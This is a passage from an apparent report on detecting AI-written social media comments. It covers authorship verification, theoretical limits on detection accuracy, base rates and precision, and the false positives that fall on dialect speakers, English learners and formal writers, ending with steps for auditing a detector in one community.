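Trokhymovych and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with a classifier trained on ready-made linguistic features of their imitations of real users. Its AUC was 0.858 on imitations of users it had not seen and 0.602 on Fox8-23, the tweets from exposed bots. The AUC of their XLM-RoBERTa classifier fell by almost exactly as much. The linguistic features thus transferred no better than those a neural network learns, and the classifier that used them had a lower AUC to begin with. On Fox8-23, it barely beat GECScore, the zero-shot method based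 on grammar correction.

The feature classifier's accuracy also varied by language, with an AUC of 0.909 in English, 0.832 in Arabic, 0.760 in Korean and 0.716 in Chinese. It was much better at detecting imitations by a model given only a profile of the user (0.901) than those by a model also given five of the user's older discussions (0.817).

### Comparing a comment with the account's earlier writing

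Kumarage and colleagues also considered a credible Twitter account that someone hijacks and then runs with a language model. They built 250 artificial timelines of 25 tweets, each of which switched from human to machine tweets at one point, and looked for the switch as follows:

1. They computed every style feature for each tweet, so that each feature became a series of 25 numbers.
2. An algorithm searched each series for a point where the values changed abruptly.
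3. If at least 15% of the features showed a change, the method reported a new author.
4. It placed the switch at the tweet on which most of those features agreed.

The method found the exact tweet in 82.2% of the timelines and came within two tweets in 89.2%. Guessing among the 24 possible positions would be right about 4% of the time.

This test was easier than a moderator's task because every timeline contained a switch. The results therefore don't show how often the method would wrongly report one in an ordinary person's timeline. When no single user had posted enough tweets, the researchers combined several people's. The method also assumes a single switch, but someone who uses a chatbot for occasional replies switches back and forth.

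More recent work treats the problem as authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter et al., 2026) assembled more than 400,000 pairs of German posts from Twitter and Reddit. Its best model, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the best existing method. Half the pairs had the same author, so always answering "same author" would score 0.67. The existing methods' F1 score rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1 at 900.

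Kiefer and colleagues excluded posts of fewer than 25 words to focus on texts with meaningful stylistic features. All four sample comments are shorter than that. Verification models also need training in the right language, since one trained on English tweets scored 0.12 lower on the German ones.

A verification model can also attribute two texts to the same author because they cover the same subject. In a Reddit experiment that Wang describes, the AUC was 0.79 when the pairs by different authors came from anywhere on the site, but 0.58 when they came from the same conversation. An account that moves from football to politics might therefore appear to have a new author.

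People's styles also change for innocent reasons. In German forum posts, reviews and fan fiction, the F1 score for authorship verification fell from 0.90 for texts a year apart to 0.69 for texts nine to ten years apart. Tweets typed on a phone differ slightly from those the same people type on a computer. Correcting and rewriting tools have larger effects. In one test on blogs, a grammar corrector lowered the accuracy of author identification by 15 percentage points, and heavy rewriting by a language model lowered it by 66.5 points. A change of style is therefore a reason to look at an account more closely, but it is weak evidence that a bot has taken over.

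It is less clear how well a comparison with past posts would expose a deliberate imitator. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) concludes that prompting a model to impersonate someone isn't enough to evade authorship verification. But in work on French literature that Wang cites, a classifier that was 97% accurate on real texts was only 66% accurate on language models' imitations of the same writers. Neither result settles how well the comparison would work on ten-word comments.

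Software that compares a comment with an account's past writing also poses a privacy risk, because it can link two accounts that a person wants to keep separate. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) warns that authorship verification could strip writers of their anonymity and assist mass surveillance.

### Reasons people can check, and dialect

The main advantage of style features is that a moderator can see and dispute the reason for a flag. If a classifier adds up weighted counts, as El Attar and colleagues' does, a moderator can see, for example, that a comment scored high because it had no spelling errors and four words of affection. The accused user can then explain that they were congratulating a friend. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) uses 30 explicitly defined features for the same reason. Flags from Li and Zhang's classifier are harder to explain because it weighs features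 in combination, and their ranking of features is an average over many comments, so it doesn't show why a particular comment was flagged.

A visible reason for a classification can still be wrong, especially when the comment is in dialect. A grammar checker built for standard English would probably count four errors in comment B, although the comment follows the rules of its dialect. On Weibo, a small group of human-written comments had a high error rate, which Li and Zhang think may reflect deliberate slang. A classifier trained on such data would tend to treat "errors" as a sign of a human author, so it would risk mislabeling people who write carefully or use a spelling checker.

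Word lists cause similar trouble. A standard list finds four function words in comment B ("he", "been", "that" and "why") but misses "yall" and "ion". Wang notes that one remedy is to build the list from the most frequent words in the comments themselves, so that it includes forms such as "cuz" for "because". Character sequences avoid the problem of word lists, but they still need examples of the dialect for comparison.

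Comment C ("bhai update ke baad phone itna slow ho gaya, kya karu") is harder to measure. It contains at least three Hindi function words, "ke", "itna" and "kya", but a Hindi list in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script, matches none of them because they are written in Latin letters. An English list also matches nothing in the comment. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) examines ten collections of mixed Hindi and English and reports that mixed text is hard to separate from the noisy and single-language posts around it.

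Existing stylometric work on Arabic and South Asian languages mostly concerns longer or more formal writing. *The Arabic AI Fingerprint* (Al-Shaibani and Ahmed, 2025) includes a "social media" collection, but it consists of book and hotel reviews that average 890 words and are mainly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety. Al-Shaibani and Ahmed told the models to preserve any dialect expressions when polishing the reviews, a useful precaution for anyone building a test set. *IndicDetect* (2026) covers Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, and its Tamil film reviews are at least 30 sentences long by design. For Urdu, Anabtawi's *A Stylometric and Statistical Pipeline for Urdu AI-Generated Text Classification* combines character sequences with the rate of repeated words, punctuation density and markers of formal grammar. The grammar markers would be of little use on a casual comment in Latin letters.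 None of these studies tests short comments that mix languages, so a platform that wanted to measure style in comments like C would first have to work out which features to count, together with people who write that way.

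## How many words or posts a detector needs

Every kind of detector described so far works worse on short comments, and better engineering can fix only part of the problem. Either a person or a language model could write comment D ("Great point! I totally agree with this 🙌"), and the shorter a comment is, the more likely it is that either could have written it. The size of this overlap limits how accurate any detector can be.

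### Overlap and the best possible detector

Total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. It is 0 if every text is as likely to come from one source as from the other, and 1 if the sources have no text in common. For example, suppose people and a model only ever write four different replies to a holiday photo.

| Reply | People | Model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
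| "Great photo!" | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| "Love this" | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| "lol" | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| "where is this" | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities for each reply, here 0.3. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it equivalently as the largest gap between the two sources in the probability of any event. Here that event is a reply of either "Great photo!" or "Love this", which the model writes 90% of the time and people write 60% of the time. A detector that flags these two replies has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 60%, and no other rule gives a gap of more than 30 points.

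*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) shows that when half of the texts are machine-written, the lowest average error any detector can reach is (1 − TV)/2. In the photo example, that is 35%, compared with 50% for guessing. Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which would mean the model could never produce a text that a person might write, but both could write comment D.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the same idea into a limit on AUC:

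AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

A detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of detection rate against false-positive rate, the highest possible line therefore starts at TV and rises steadily, reaching 1 when the false-positive rate is 1 − TV. The area under this line is the whole square minus a triangle whose two short sides are both 1 − TV. That gives a maximum AUC of 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, or 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. With a TV of 0.3, the highest possible AUC is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755.

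| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

For many pairs of sources, even the best detector falls short of these limits. The best detector for the four photo replies has an AUC of only 0.67. But Sadasivan and colleagues also prove that for any human source there is some machine source for which a detector reaches the AUC limit exactly.

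### Whether better models close the gap

The pessimistic conclusion of Sadasivan and colleagues depends on the assumption that more advanced models imitate people more closely and so have a lower total variation distance (TV) from human text. They tested this first on artificial three-token texts, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger models had a lower TV. They then compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. Real vocabularies are too large to estimate TV directly, so they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Larger versions of GPT-2 had a lower TV at every sequence length.

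This is weak evidence about today's comments. Sorting tens of thousands of tokens into five groups hides most differences in wording, and GPT-2, a base model that continues web text, doesn't write in the distinctive style of chat assistants.

Measured results give a firmer idea of TV, because the limit also works in reverse. If a detector reaches an AUC of A, TV must be at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). When Dawkins and colleagues asked GPT-4o for casual tweets, counting emoji gave an AUC of 0.96, so TV was at least 0.72. After they fine-tuned the text generator, their best detector was 71.6% accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.43 on a balanced test. The true value could be higher, since their detector might have missed some differences. TV therefore depends heavily on how someone prompts or trains a model, as well as on the model's size.

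The number of words or posts needed also depends on which people the model is imitating. Schnell points out that neither human nor machine writing has a single distribution. A model's standard English may be easy to distinguish from comments in the community where comment B ("he been told yall that, ion know why folks still arguing") fit in, but hard to distinguish from the polished English of people writing in a second language.

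### Evidence accumulates

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* argues that this limit is too pessimistic whenever a tester can collect more text. For n independent texts from the same source, TV approaches 1 exponentially:

TV for n texts ≈ 1 − exp(−n × I).

Here I is the Chernoff information, which is above zero unless the two sources are identical. In the photo example it is about 0.07, so 33 replies from one source would raise TV from 0.3 to about 0.9. The number of texts needed for a given AUC grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV of a single text quadruples the number needed.

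The two results are compatible because one is about a fixed amount of text and the other is about what happens as text is added. Schnell adds that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse, but may not reduce its error to zero. Guaranteeing that the error falls to zero requires further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ as they get longer.

The experiments in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* are better evidence that more text makes detection easier than of how much easier it becomes. With news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, a simple classifier had an AUC of 0.73 on single texts and 0.97 on pairs from the same source. If both texts in a pair carried equal and independent evidence, the AUC should have risen only to about 0.81, so something else probably contributed, such as the different training data for pairs. In another test, the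 estimated AUC of the best possible detector rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. Nearly every six-word sequence occurs only once in a small collection, which makes human and machine texts look more different than they are.

### A rule for the number of tokens

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for the length of a single text. The ideal evidence score that Schnell describes is the log-likelihood ratio:

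s = log(probability that the model writes the text / probability that a person writes it).

1. If tokens are independent, s is a sum with one term for each token. The average term in machine-written text is the evidence per token, D. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.
2. A machine-written text of T tokens therefore has an average score of D × T.
3. A text with a score of S is e^S times as likely to come from the model as from a person. Human texts can therefore reach a score of S or more with a probability of at most e^(−S).
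4. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, the tester sets the threshold at ln(1/α).
5. The average machine-written text reaches that threshold when D × T = ln(1/α), so

T = ln(1/α) / D.

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate needs ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats of evidence. If each token supplies 0.05 nats, a value assumed for this example, the text needs about 92 tokens, or roughly 70 English words.

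The required length depends more on the evidence per token, D, than on the strictness of the threshold. Halving D doubles the required length to 184 tokens, whereas lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only 46. Comment D has about nine tokens, which provide 0.45 nats of evidence at 0.05 nats each. The model is only about 1.6 times as likely as a person to write a typical machine-written comment of that length.

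The rule describes the average text, so about half of the machine-written texts of 92 tokens would fall short of the threshold. But step 3 is cautious, and the real false-positive rate would usually be below 1%, so a tester who measured it could lower the threshold and catch more of these texts. The table shows results for an ideal detector whose scores follow a normal curve, again at 0.05 nats per token.

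| Tokens | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.84 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 46% |
| 92 | 0.98 | 76% |
| 200 | 0.999 | 98% |

The watermark calculation gave a similar pattern, for the same reason.

Real tokens are not independent, and the rule usually fails by promising too much. Three things reduce the evidence that later tokens add:

- **One choice settles many tokens.** Once a model has chosen to be warm, "great", "totally" and "love" all follow from that choice, so the third friendly word says little that the first did not.
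- **Some tokens are nearly forced.** After "I totally agree", people and models both write "with".
- **Part of the text has another author.** Quotations, links and headlines add length but no evidence about who wrote the rest.

Steps 3 and 4 still hold if the tester scores each token given the ones before it, but step 2 fails because D gets smaller as the text goes on. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* extends its result to dependent samples by dividing them into groups, such as sentences on one topic. The required number of samples then rises with the size of the groups and with how strongly the samples within each group depend on one another.

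### Measured accuracy by length

Trokhymovych and colleagues measured how message length affected the detection of their imitations of real users, after excluding messages of fewer than ten characters. The table shows the AUC by message length.

| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50 to 150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on imitations | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on imitations | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
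| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on MultiSocial | 0.632 | 0.686 | 0.786 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.781 |
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| GECScore | 0.593 | 0.663 | 0.722 |
| OSM-Det | 0.577 | 0.643 | 0.591 |

Comments A and D, at 35 and 40 characters, are in the shortest group. Comments B and C, at 56 and 53, are barely long enough for the next group.

OSM-Det did worse on the longest messages than on medium-length ones. Extra text can hurt a real detector that relies on misleading features of it, though it can't hurt the best possible detector.

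If scores follow normal curves, an AUC of 0.920 corresponds to a detection rate of about 37% at 1% false positives, and Fast-DetectGPT's 0.620 to about 3%. Converted into total evidence, the AUCs in the three groups give about 2.0, 3.9 and 5.4 nats for XLM-RoBERTa trained on imitations, and about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for Fast-DetectGPT. If a message of under 50 characters has around a dozen tokens, XLM-RoBERTa extracts more than 0.15 nats per token and Fast-DetectGPT less than 0.01. The assumed 0.05 nats per token falls between the rates for a detector trained on the kind of text it has to detect and one without that training.

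The classifier's evidence also grows more slowly than message length. Messages in the longest group are at least three times as long as those in the shortest but give only 2.7 times as much evidence.

These figures are favourable to the classifiers trained on imitations, which scored only 0.71 to 0.72 on Fox8-23, the tweets from exposed bots.

### Averaging an account's posts

A moderator can often get more text by reading the account's other comments. Trokhymovych and colleagues scored each of a user's messages separately and used the mean as the user's score. The table compares the AUC for single tweets and whole accounts on Fox8-23.

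| Detector | Single tweets | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, trained on imitations | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on imitations | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on imitations | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Linguistic features, trained on imitations | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| OSM-Det | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| GECScore | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on MultiSocial | 0.582 | 0.744 |
| Binoculars | 0.550 | 0.688 |
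| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.543 | 0.672 |

They also drew 100 random samples of each user's tweets at each sample size to find out how many tweets were necessary. With 20 tweets per account, the mBERT classifier reached an AUC of about 0.97.

Averaging works because random variation in the scores of single tweets cancels out. Averaging n independent tweets multiplies the gap between human and machine scores, measured in standard deviations, by √n. Starting from an AUC of 0.72, 20 independent tweets should give about 0.995. The measured 0.97 matches what about 10 independent tweets would give, and the 0.989 for whole accounts, with up to 200 tweets each, matches about 15.

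The shortfall probably occurs because an account's tweets share a writer and often a subject. Some people write in a way that scores high every time, and averaging their scores doesn't correct for that. A larger sample therefore makes a false alarm more likely for a person whose style resembles a model's.

Averaging over many posts doesn't remove accidental differences between collections, such as the subjects and dates of the bot and human accounts' tweets in Fox8-23. A classifier that responds slightly to subject or date in each tweet will respond strongly to them in the average of a hundred tweets.

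Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that the bots in Fox8-23 were relatively easy to spot, so these results may not hold for today's bots. They also say nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review any penalty.

### Finding campaigns

An operator can avoid an account-level check by spreading comments over many accounts. The comments may still arrive close together and on one subject, so a tester can pool them by time and subject instead.

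Suppose a topic normally attracts 1,000 comments an hour and a detector wrongly flags 5% of human ones. An operator adds 100 machine-written comments, of which the detector catches 40. It now flags about 90 of 1,100 comments, when 55 would be normal. That count would typically vary by about 7 by chance, so an excess of 35 is a clear signal. The flags are good evidence that the thread is unusual, but poor evidence that any particular comment is machine-written, because 50 of the 90 flagged comments are human. If the operator had added only 10 comments, the excess would have been 3 or 4, too small to distinguish from chance.

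In *Lost in Transformation*, Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023) tested older classifiers and a neural network that learns by comparing pairs of messages. They found that unreliable classifiers could still reveal a campaign if it spread a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026, PLOS ONE) extended the approach from time alone to users, time and topics together. Grimme mixed messages written by a GPT model into real streams and compared several detectors, of which RoBERTa did best. Grouping RoBERTa's scores this way revealed clear patterns of small campaigns in the artificial test streams. Grimme then applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

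The election result is weaker evidence than the test on artificial streams, because nobody knows which of the real posts a model wrote. A rise in flagged posts could also come from a change in subject or in how people write. The calculation above assumes a stable false-positive rate, but a thread of birthday wishes, full of short, friendly stock phrases, might well produce a spike in flagged posts even if people wrote them all.

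Researchers were finding coordinated campaigns before chat assistants existed, without judging the wording. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* studied astroturfing, in which paid agents pose as a grassroots movement. It found similar patterns of coordinated messages in campaigns on several continents. Its explanation is that hired agents, unlike real supporters, have little reason to create distinct personas or vary their behaviour. Language models weaken this clue because they make it very easy to vary the wording. The timing and the shared message are harder to disguise, because a campaign needs them to have any effect.

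*Manufactured debate* (Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint investigation by European public broadcasters of at least 17.5 million comments on the Instagram and Facebook accounts of nine news outlets, from April 2025 to March 2026. The investigation found bot-driven hate speech, political campaigns and commercial spam, with more coordinated activity about Iran than about any other topic. These findings are evidence of coordination, but they are little evidence of whether people or machines wrote the comments. Such an investigation would detect a troll farm whose staff type every comment but miss a lone user who posts ChatGPT's answers.

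### Where pooling fails

A new account has few or no past posts whose scores a detector can average. An operator who knows that 20 posts are enough to expose an account can abandon it after five. The mean of a few scores also varies more than the mean of many, so a threshold that is safe for accounts with 100 posts will wrongly flag a larger share of people who have posted only three times.

Some people comment once on a local news story and never return. If that comment isn't part of a wave of similar ones, the tester has only its text, so the limits for single short texts apply in full.

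Pooling also assumes that one source wrote everything. If a person uses a chatbot for one reply in five, the account's average moves only a fifth as far towards the machine side, so reaching the same certainty takes 25 times as many posts (for example, 500 instead of 20). Judging the account by its most suspicious post doesn't solve this, because at a false-positive rate of 1% per post, a person who has written 100 posts without any help has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged. Even a correct finding that an account sometimes uses a model doesn't show which replies the model wrote, and a moderator needs to know that to enforce a rule about a particular comment.

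## Setting the threshold and counting who is wrongly flagged

When a moderator has only one comment to judge, a flag is useful only if it is probably right, which is what precision measures.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments in a week and 500 of them are machine-written, a base rate of 5%. At the moderator's threshold, the detector has a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 200 of the 500 machine-written comments and 95 of the 9,500 human ones. The precision is 200/295, or 68%, so people wrote nearly a third of the flagged comments.

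Now suppose the forum's members write in a dialect for which the false-positive rate is 4%. At the same threshold, the detector still catches 200 machine-written comments, but it wrongly flags 380 human ones, so its precision falls to 34%.

For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false-positive rate f,

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

The table applies this formula to other base rates, keeping the detection rate at 40%.

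| Base rate | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 4% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 9% |
| 2.5% | 51% | 20% |
| 5% | 68% | 34% |
| 20% | 91% | 71% |
| 40% | 96% | 87% |

When machine-written comments are rare, a better detection rate improves precision less than one might expect. If 1% of comments are machine-written and the false positive rate is 1%, doubling the detection rate from 40% to 80% raises precision only from 29% to 45%.

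An average over the whole forum can hide a higher false-positive rate for one group. If dialect writers post 950 of the 9,500 human comments, the detector wrongly flags 38 of theirs and about 86 of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is 1.3%, which looks acceptable, but dialect writers post 10% of the human comments and 31% of the wrongly flagged ones.

### What share of comments is machine-written

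Nobody can count the machine-written comments on a platform directly, so researchers run a detector and report the share it flags. That share, q, includes false alarms and leaves out missed comments. If the error rates are known, a simple correction gives the base rate:

b = (q − f) / (d − f).

The estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the detector, which is the very thing a moderator wants to judge.

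Sun and colleagues' detector, OSM-Det, flagged 1.31% of Reddit comments in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2.45% in July 2024. Its false-positive rate on older human texts from Reddit was 1.70%. At that rate, if it catches 98% of machine-written comments, about its accuracy on its own test set, the base rate in July 2024 was 0.8%. If the January 2022 figure is the true false-positive rate and the detector catches only 40%, the base rate was 2.9%. With the earlier example's error rates, a moderator would get a precision of 24% at the lower base rate and 54% at the higher one.

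Subtracting false positives hardly affects high figures. On Medium, the flagged share rose from 1.77% in January 2022 to 37.03% in October 2024, and the correction changes the October 2024 figure by less than a percentage point. On Quora, the flagged share peaked at 38.95% in August 2023 and fell to about 20% by autumn 2024. But most of these blog articles and answers are far longer than a comment. All the corrections also assume that the false-positive rate stays the same on new material, but OSM-Det's rate changed on Zhou and Zhan's disaster posts.

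*Machines in the Crowd?* collected 38.1 million Reddit comments but scored only the 9.0 million that had at least 250 tokens. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled its estimate of machine-written text, and the study does not claim an exact figure for Reddit as a whole.

The study's results for r/teenagers may include false alarms. This community had the highest monthly peak of those the study lists, 8.46% in February 2023, but the detector was already flagging long comments there in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. The researchers read some of these comments, found them repetitive and unpunctuated, and attributed them to older text generators. But teenagers who repeatedly paste the same joke would produce similar text, and repetition makes words predictable, which the detector counts as evidence of a machine.

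The newest figures come from two companies that sell detectors and so benefit from high numbers. Both collect data through browser extensions that scan posts as users scroll. GPTZero's *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that its tool flagged 18% of the posts it scanned on five social networks between July and October 2026. It flagged 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube.

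News coverage can apply such a figure too broadly. Hutchinson (2026), in *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, presents it as about 20% of social media overall being AI-generated, but GPTZero measured what its tool flagged in the feeds of people who had installed an AI detector. Those feeds may not represent social media overall, because platforms choose which posts appear in them and these users may follow different accounts from everyone else.

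In *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, Spero (2026) reports for Pangram that the company's detector flagged one in four long posts. The data come from users who agreed to share their scans. The Decoder, a technology news site, reproduces Pangram's table for April to June 2026, which separates posts of 50 to 250 words from longer ones. On X, the detector flagged 9% of the shorter posts and 29% of the longer ones. The table has no figures for posts under 50 words, and all four sample comments are that short.

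For Reddit alone, the published estimates differ widely.

| Publisher | What the detector scored | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues (academic) | Comments, July 2024 | 2.45% |
| *Machines in the Crowd?* (academic) | Comments of at least 250 tokens in r/teenagers, February 2023 | 8.46% |
| GPTZero (vendor) | Posts in users' feeds, July to October 2026 | About 5% |
| Pangram (vendor) | Posts of 50 to 250 words, April to June 2026 | 3% |
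| Pangram (vendor) | Posts of more than 250 words, April to June 2026 | 13% |
| Pangram (vendor) | Replies, April to June 2026 | About 2% |

Most of these differences may reflect what each publisher scored. Replies are closest to ordinary comments, and at a base rate of 2%, 45% of the comments flagged by the detector in the example would be machine-written and 55% would be written by people.

A forum can roughly estimate its detector's false-positive rate by running the detector on posts from before ChatGPT and measuring the share it flags. A Pew Research Center study reported by Fortune (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of web pages in July 2026, compared with about 2% five years earlier. Few of the older pages can have been machine-written, so most of that 2% is probably false alarms. This method fails if people's own writing has changed since the older text was written.

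### Essays by English learners

The best-known evidence that detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more than others comes from essays. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven popular detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays on average. According to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18.

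Those 18 essays had lower perplexity than the others, which suggests that the detectors were more likely to flag writing with a limited vocabulary. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

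The study is small, and its two groups of writers differ in age, country and task as well as first language. Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools and universities, replied that its own detector showed no such bias on a larger collection of longer texts. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) notes that the study did not test Turnitin's detector, and concludes that there was not enough evidence at the time that AI detectors had this bias.

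Later tests have found the bias again, though not in every tool. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, summarizes two of these tests. Stowe et al. (2026) tested sixteen systems and found that English learners' essays were labeled machine-written more often. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages from six everyday kinds of writing, and the openly available ones mistook up to 78% of human text for machine text. With the false-positive rate capped at 0.5%, only one commercial system could still detect machine text.

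### How the threshold changes who is flagged

In *Amplifying, Not Learning*, Smirnov (2026) trained a detector, set its threshold to catch 90% of machine texts similar to its training data, and measured how often it wrongly flagged ten kinds of human writing. Smirnov reports that it flagged formal writing by native speakers most often. The table shows seven of the ten kinds.

| Human writing | Wrongly flagged |
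|---|---|
| Formal essays by native English-speaking students | 8.0% |
| Scientific papers | 7.1% |
| *New York Times* articles | 0.8% |
| Explanations on Reddit | 0.5% |
| English learners' exam essays | About 0.1% |
| African American English | About 0.1% |
| Hindi mixed with English | About 0.1% |

This happens because a detector of this kind mainly measures how typical a text is of language model writing, and careful standard prose is more typical than slang or dialect. Smirnov concludes that the harm falls on people who write formal prose, not on those who write non-standard English. The African American English in this test comes from CORAAL, a collection of transcribed interviews, so the result may not hold for tweets such as comment B ("he been told yall that, ion know why folks still arguing").

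These figures depend heavily on the threshold. At its default setting, the same kind of detector wrongly flagged 46.5% of the texts that mix Hindi and English. A moderator who used that setting would wrongly accuse nearly half the people who write like comment C ("bhai update ke baad phone itna slow ho gaya, kya karu"), while one who used the other threshold would accuse almost none. Different thresholds may therefore explain some of the disagreement between studies.

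Changing a threshold can also change who is wrongly flagged. When Smirnov set eight detectors to wrongly flag 5% of informal human writing, four flagged 71 to 98% of formal student essays, and the other four flagged 2 to 12%. A forum that sets its threshold on casual comments could wrongly flag members who write in complete, careful sentences.

The choice of score also affects which human texts look machine-written. Smirnov compared pairs of human texts, one formal and one informal, and counted how often the formal one looked more machine-like. It did so in 67.5% of pairs with plain likelihood, 45.4% with Binoculars and 32.8% with Fast-DetectGPT. The last two scores compare a text's surprise with the expected level, which removes the bias against formal writing. But Fast-DetectGPT tended to rate the informal text as more machine-like, which is the worse error on a comment forum.

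### Correction software

English learners may still be flagged more often because they rely more on correction software. In Smirnov's tests, a light grammar correction raised the detector's estimate that a learner's essay was AI-written by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the effect on already fluent writing.

Commercial detectors can also flag human writing that a language model has lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested this on scientific abstracts. Depending on the field, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of the edited abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

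Even watermarks can put non-native speakers at a disadvantage. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xie in which native and non-native speakers used the same permitted AI help on their essays. The AI changed more of the non-native speakers' words, so their essays carried a stronger watermark and crossed the threshold more often.

If a forum's rule allows corrections, people who need more of them will get more unjustified flags.

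### Tests on short posts

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) is the closest test to ordinary comments. It pairs more than 200,000 human texts with AI versions that keep the content and imitate the writer's style. The human texts include 19,180 tweets in African American English, from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, and 10,000 messages in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. Four openly available detectors scored the texts at their default thresholds.

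Desklib, the most accurate of the four on student essays, had nearly the same F1 score for essays by Black students (0.93) and white students (0.92). It scored 0.86 for English learners and 0.92 for other students. It scored far lower on short, informal texts, with 0.27 for African American English, 0.33 for Singlish and 0.14 for sentences in Gen Z slang. It scored only 0.47 even on posts in standard American English, so informality and short length probably account for much of the drop, and dialect for part of the rest.

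F1 scores don't show how many people a detector wrongly flagged, and the other figures in *BAID* are ambiguous on this point. The paper describes scoring only the human texts, but its precision figures range from 0.01 to 0.99. If it had scored only human texts, the precision of the label "human" would always be 1, so the results probably include the AI versions.

The false-positive rate depends on which class the reported precision and recall describe. For African American English tweets, the detector E5-small had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.71, where recall is the share of a class that the detector labels correctly. If the class is "human", E5-small wrongly flagged 29% of the human tweets. If the class is "machine", and the data contains equal numbers of human and machine tweets, it wrongly flagged about 98%. For standard American English, the corresponding rates are 3% and 97%.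 The false-positive rate for African American English is therefore almost ten times that for standard American English if the class is "human", but about the same if it is "machine".

Basu and colleagues also describe removing hashtags, emoji and links from the generated texts. If the human posts kept theirs, the detectors had an accidental clue to authorship.

E5-small's false-positive rate is far too high for moderation under both readings, but how much dialect adds to the rate is unclear. A test could settle this by reporting the false-positive rate directly, on comments of matched length and subject, at a threshold set beforehand.

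There is even less evidence about other groups. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 public detectors on non-native English writing, but the writing was academic. None of these studies measures false positives on short comments in Arabic dialects, Indian or Nigerian English, or Spanish mixed with English. A forum whose members write in these ways has to run its own test.

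### Auditing a detector for one community

The procedure below adapts the earlier checklist for test sets to one community's own comments.

1. **Choose the groups with the community.** Ask members which ways of writing are common in the forum and whom others have already accused of using AI. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* criticizes earlier studies for looking for unfairness only in attributes of the writer, such as dialect or first language. The groups can also reflect how people write, for instance by dictation, on a phone or with correction software.
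2. **Do not guess anyone's group from their text.** Software that guesses dialect tends to fail on the same comments as the detector, so it could sort the wrongly flagged ones into the wrong group. Ask volunteers to describe themselves, or group comments by where people posted them, such as a Singlish channel.
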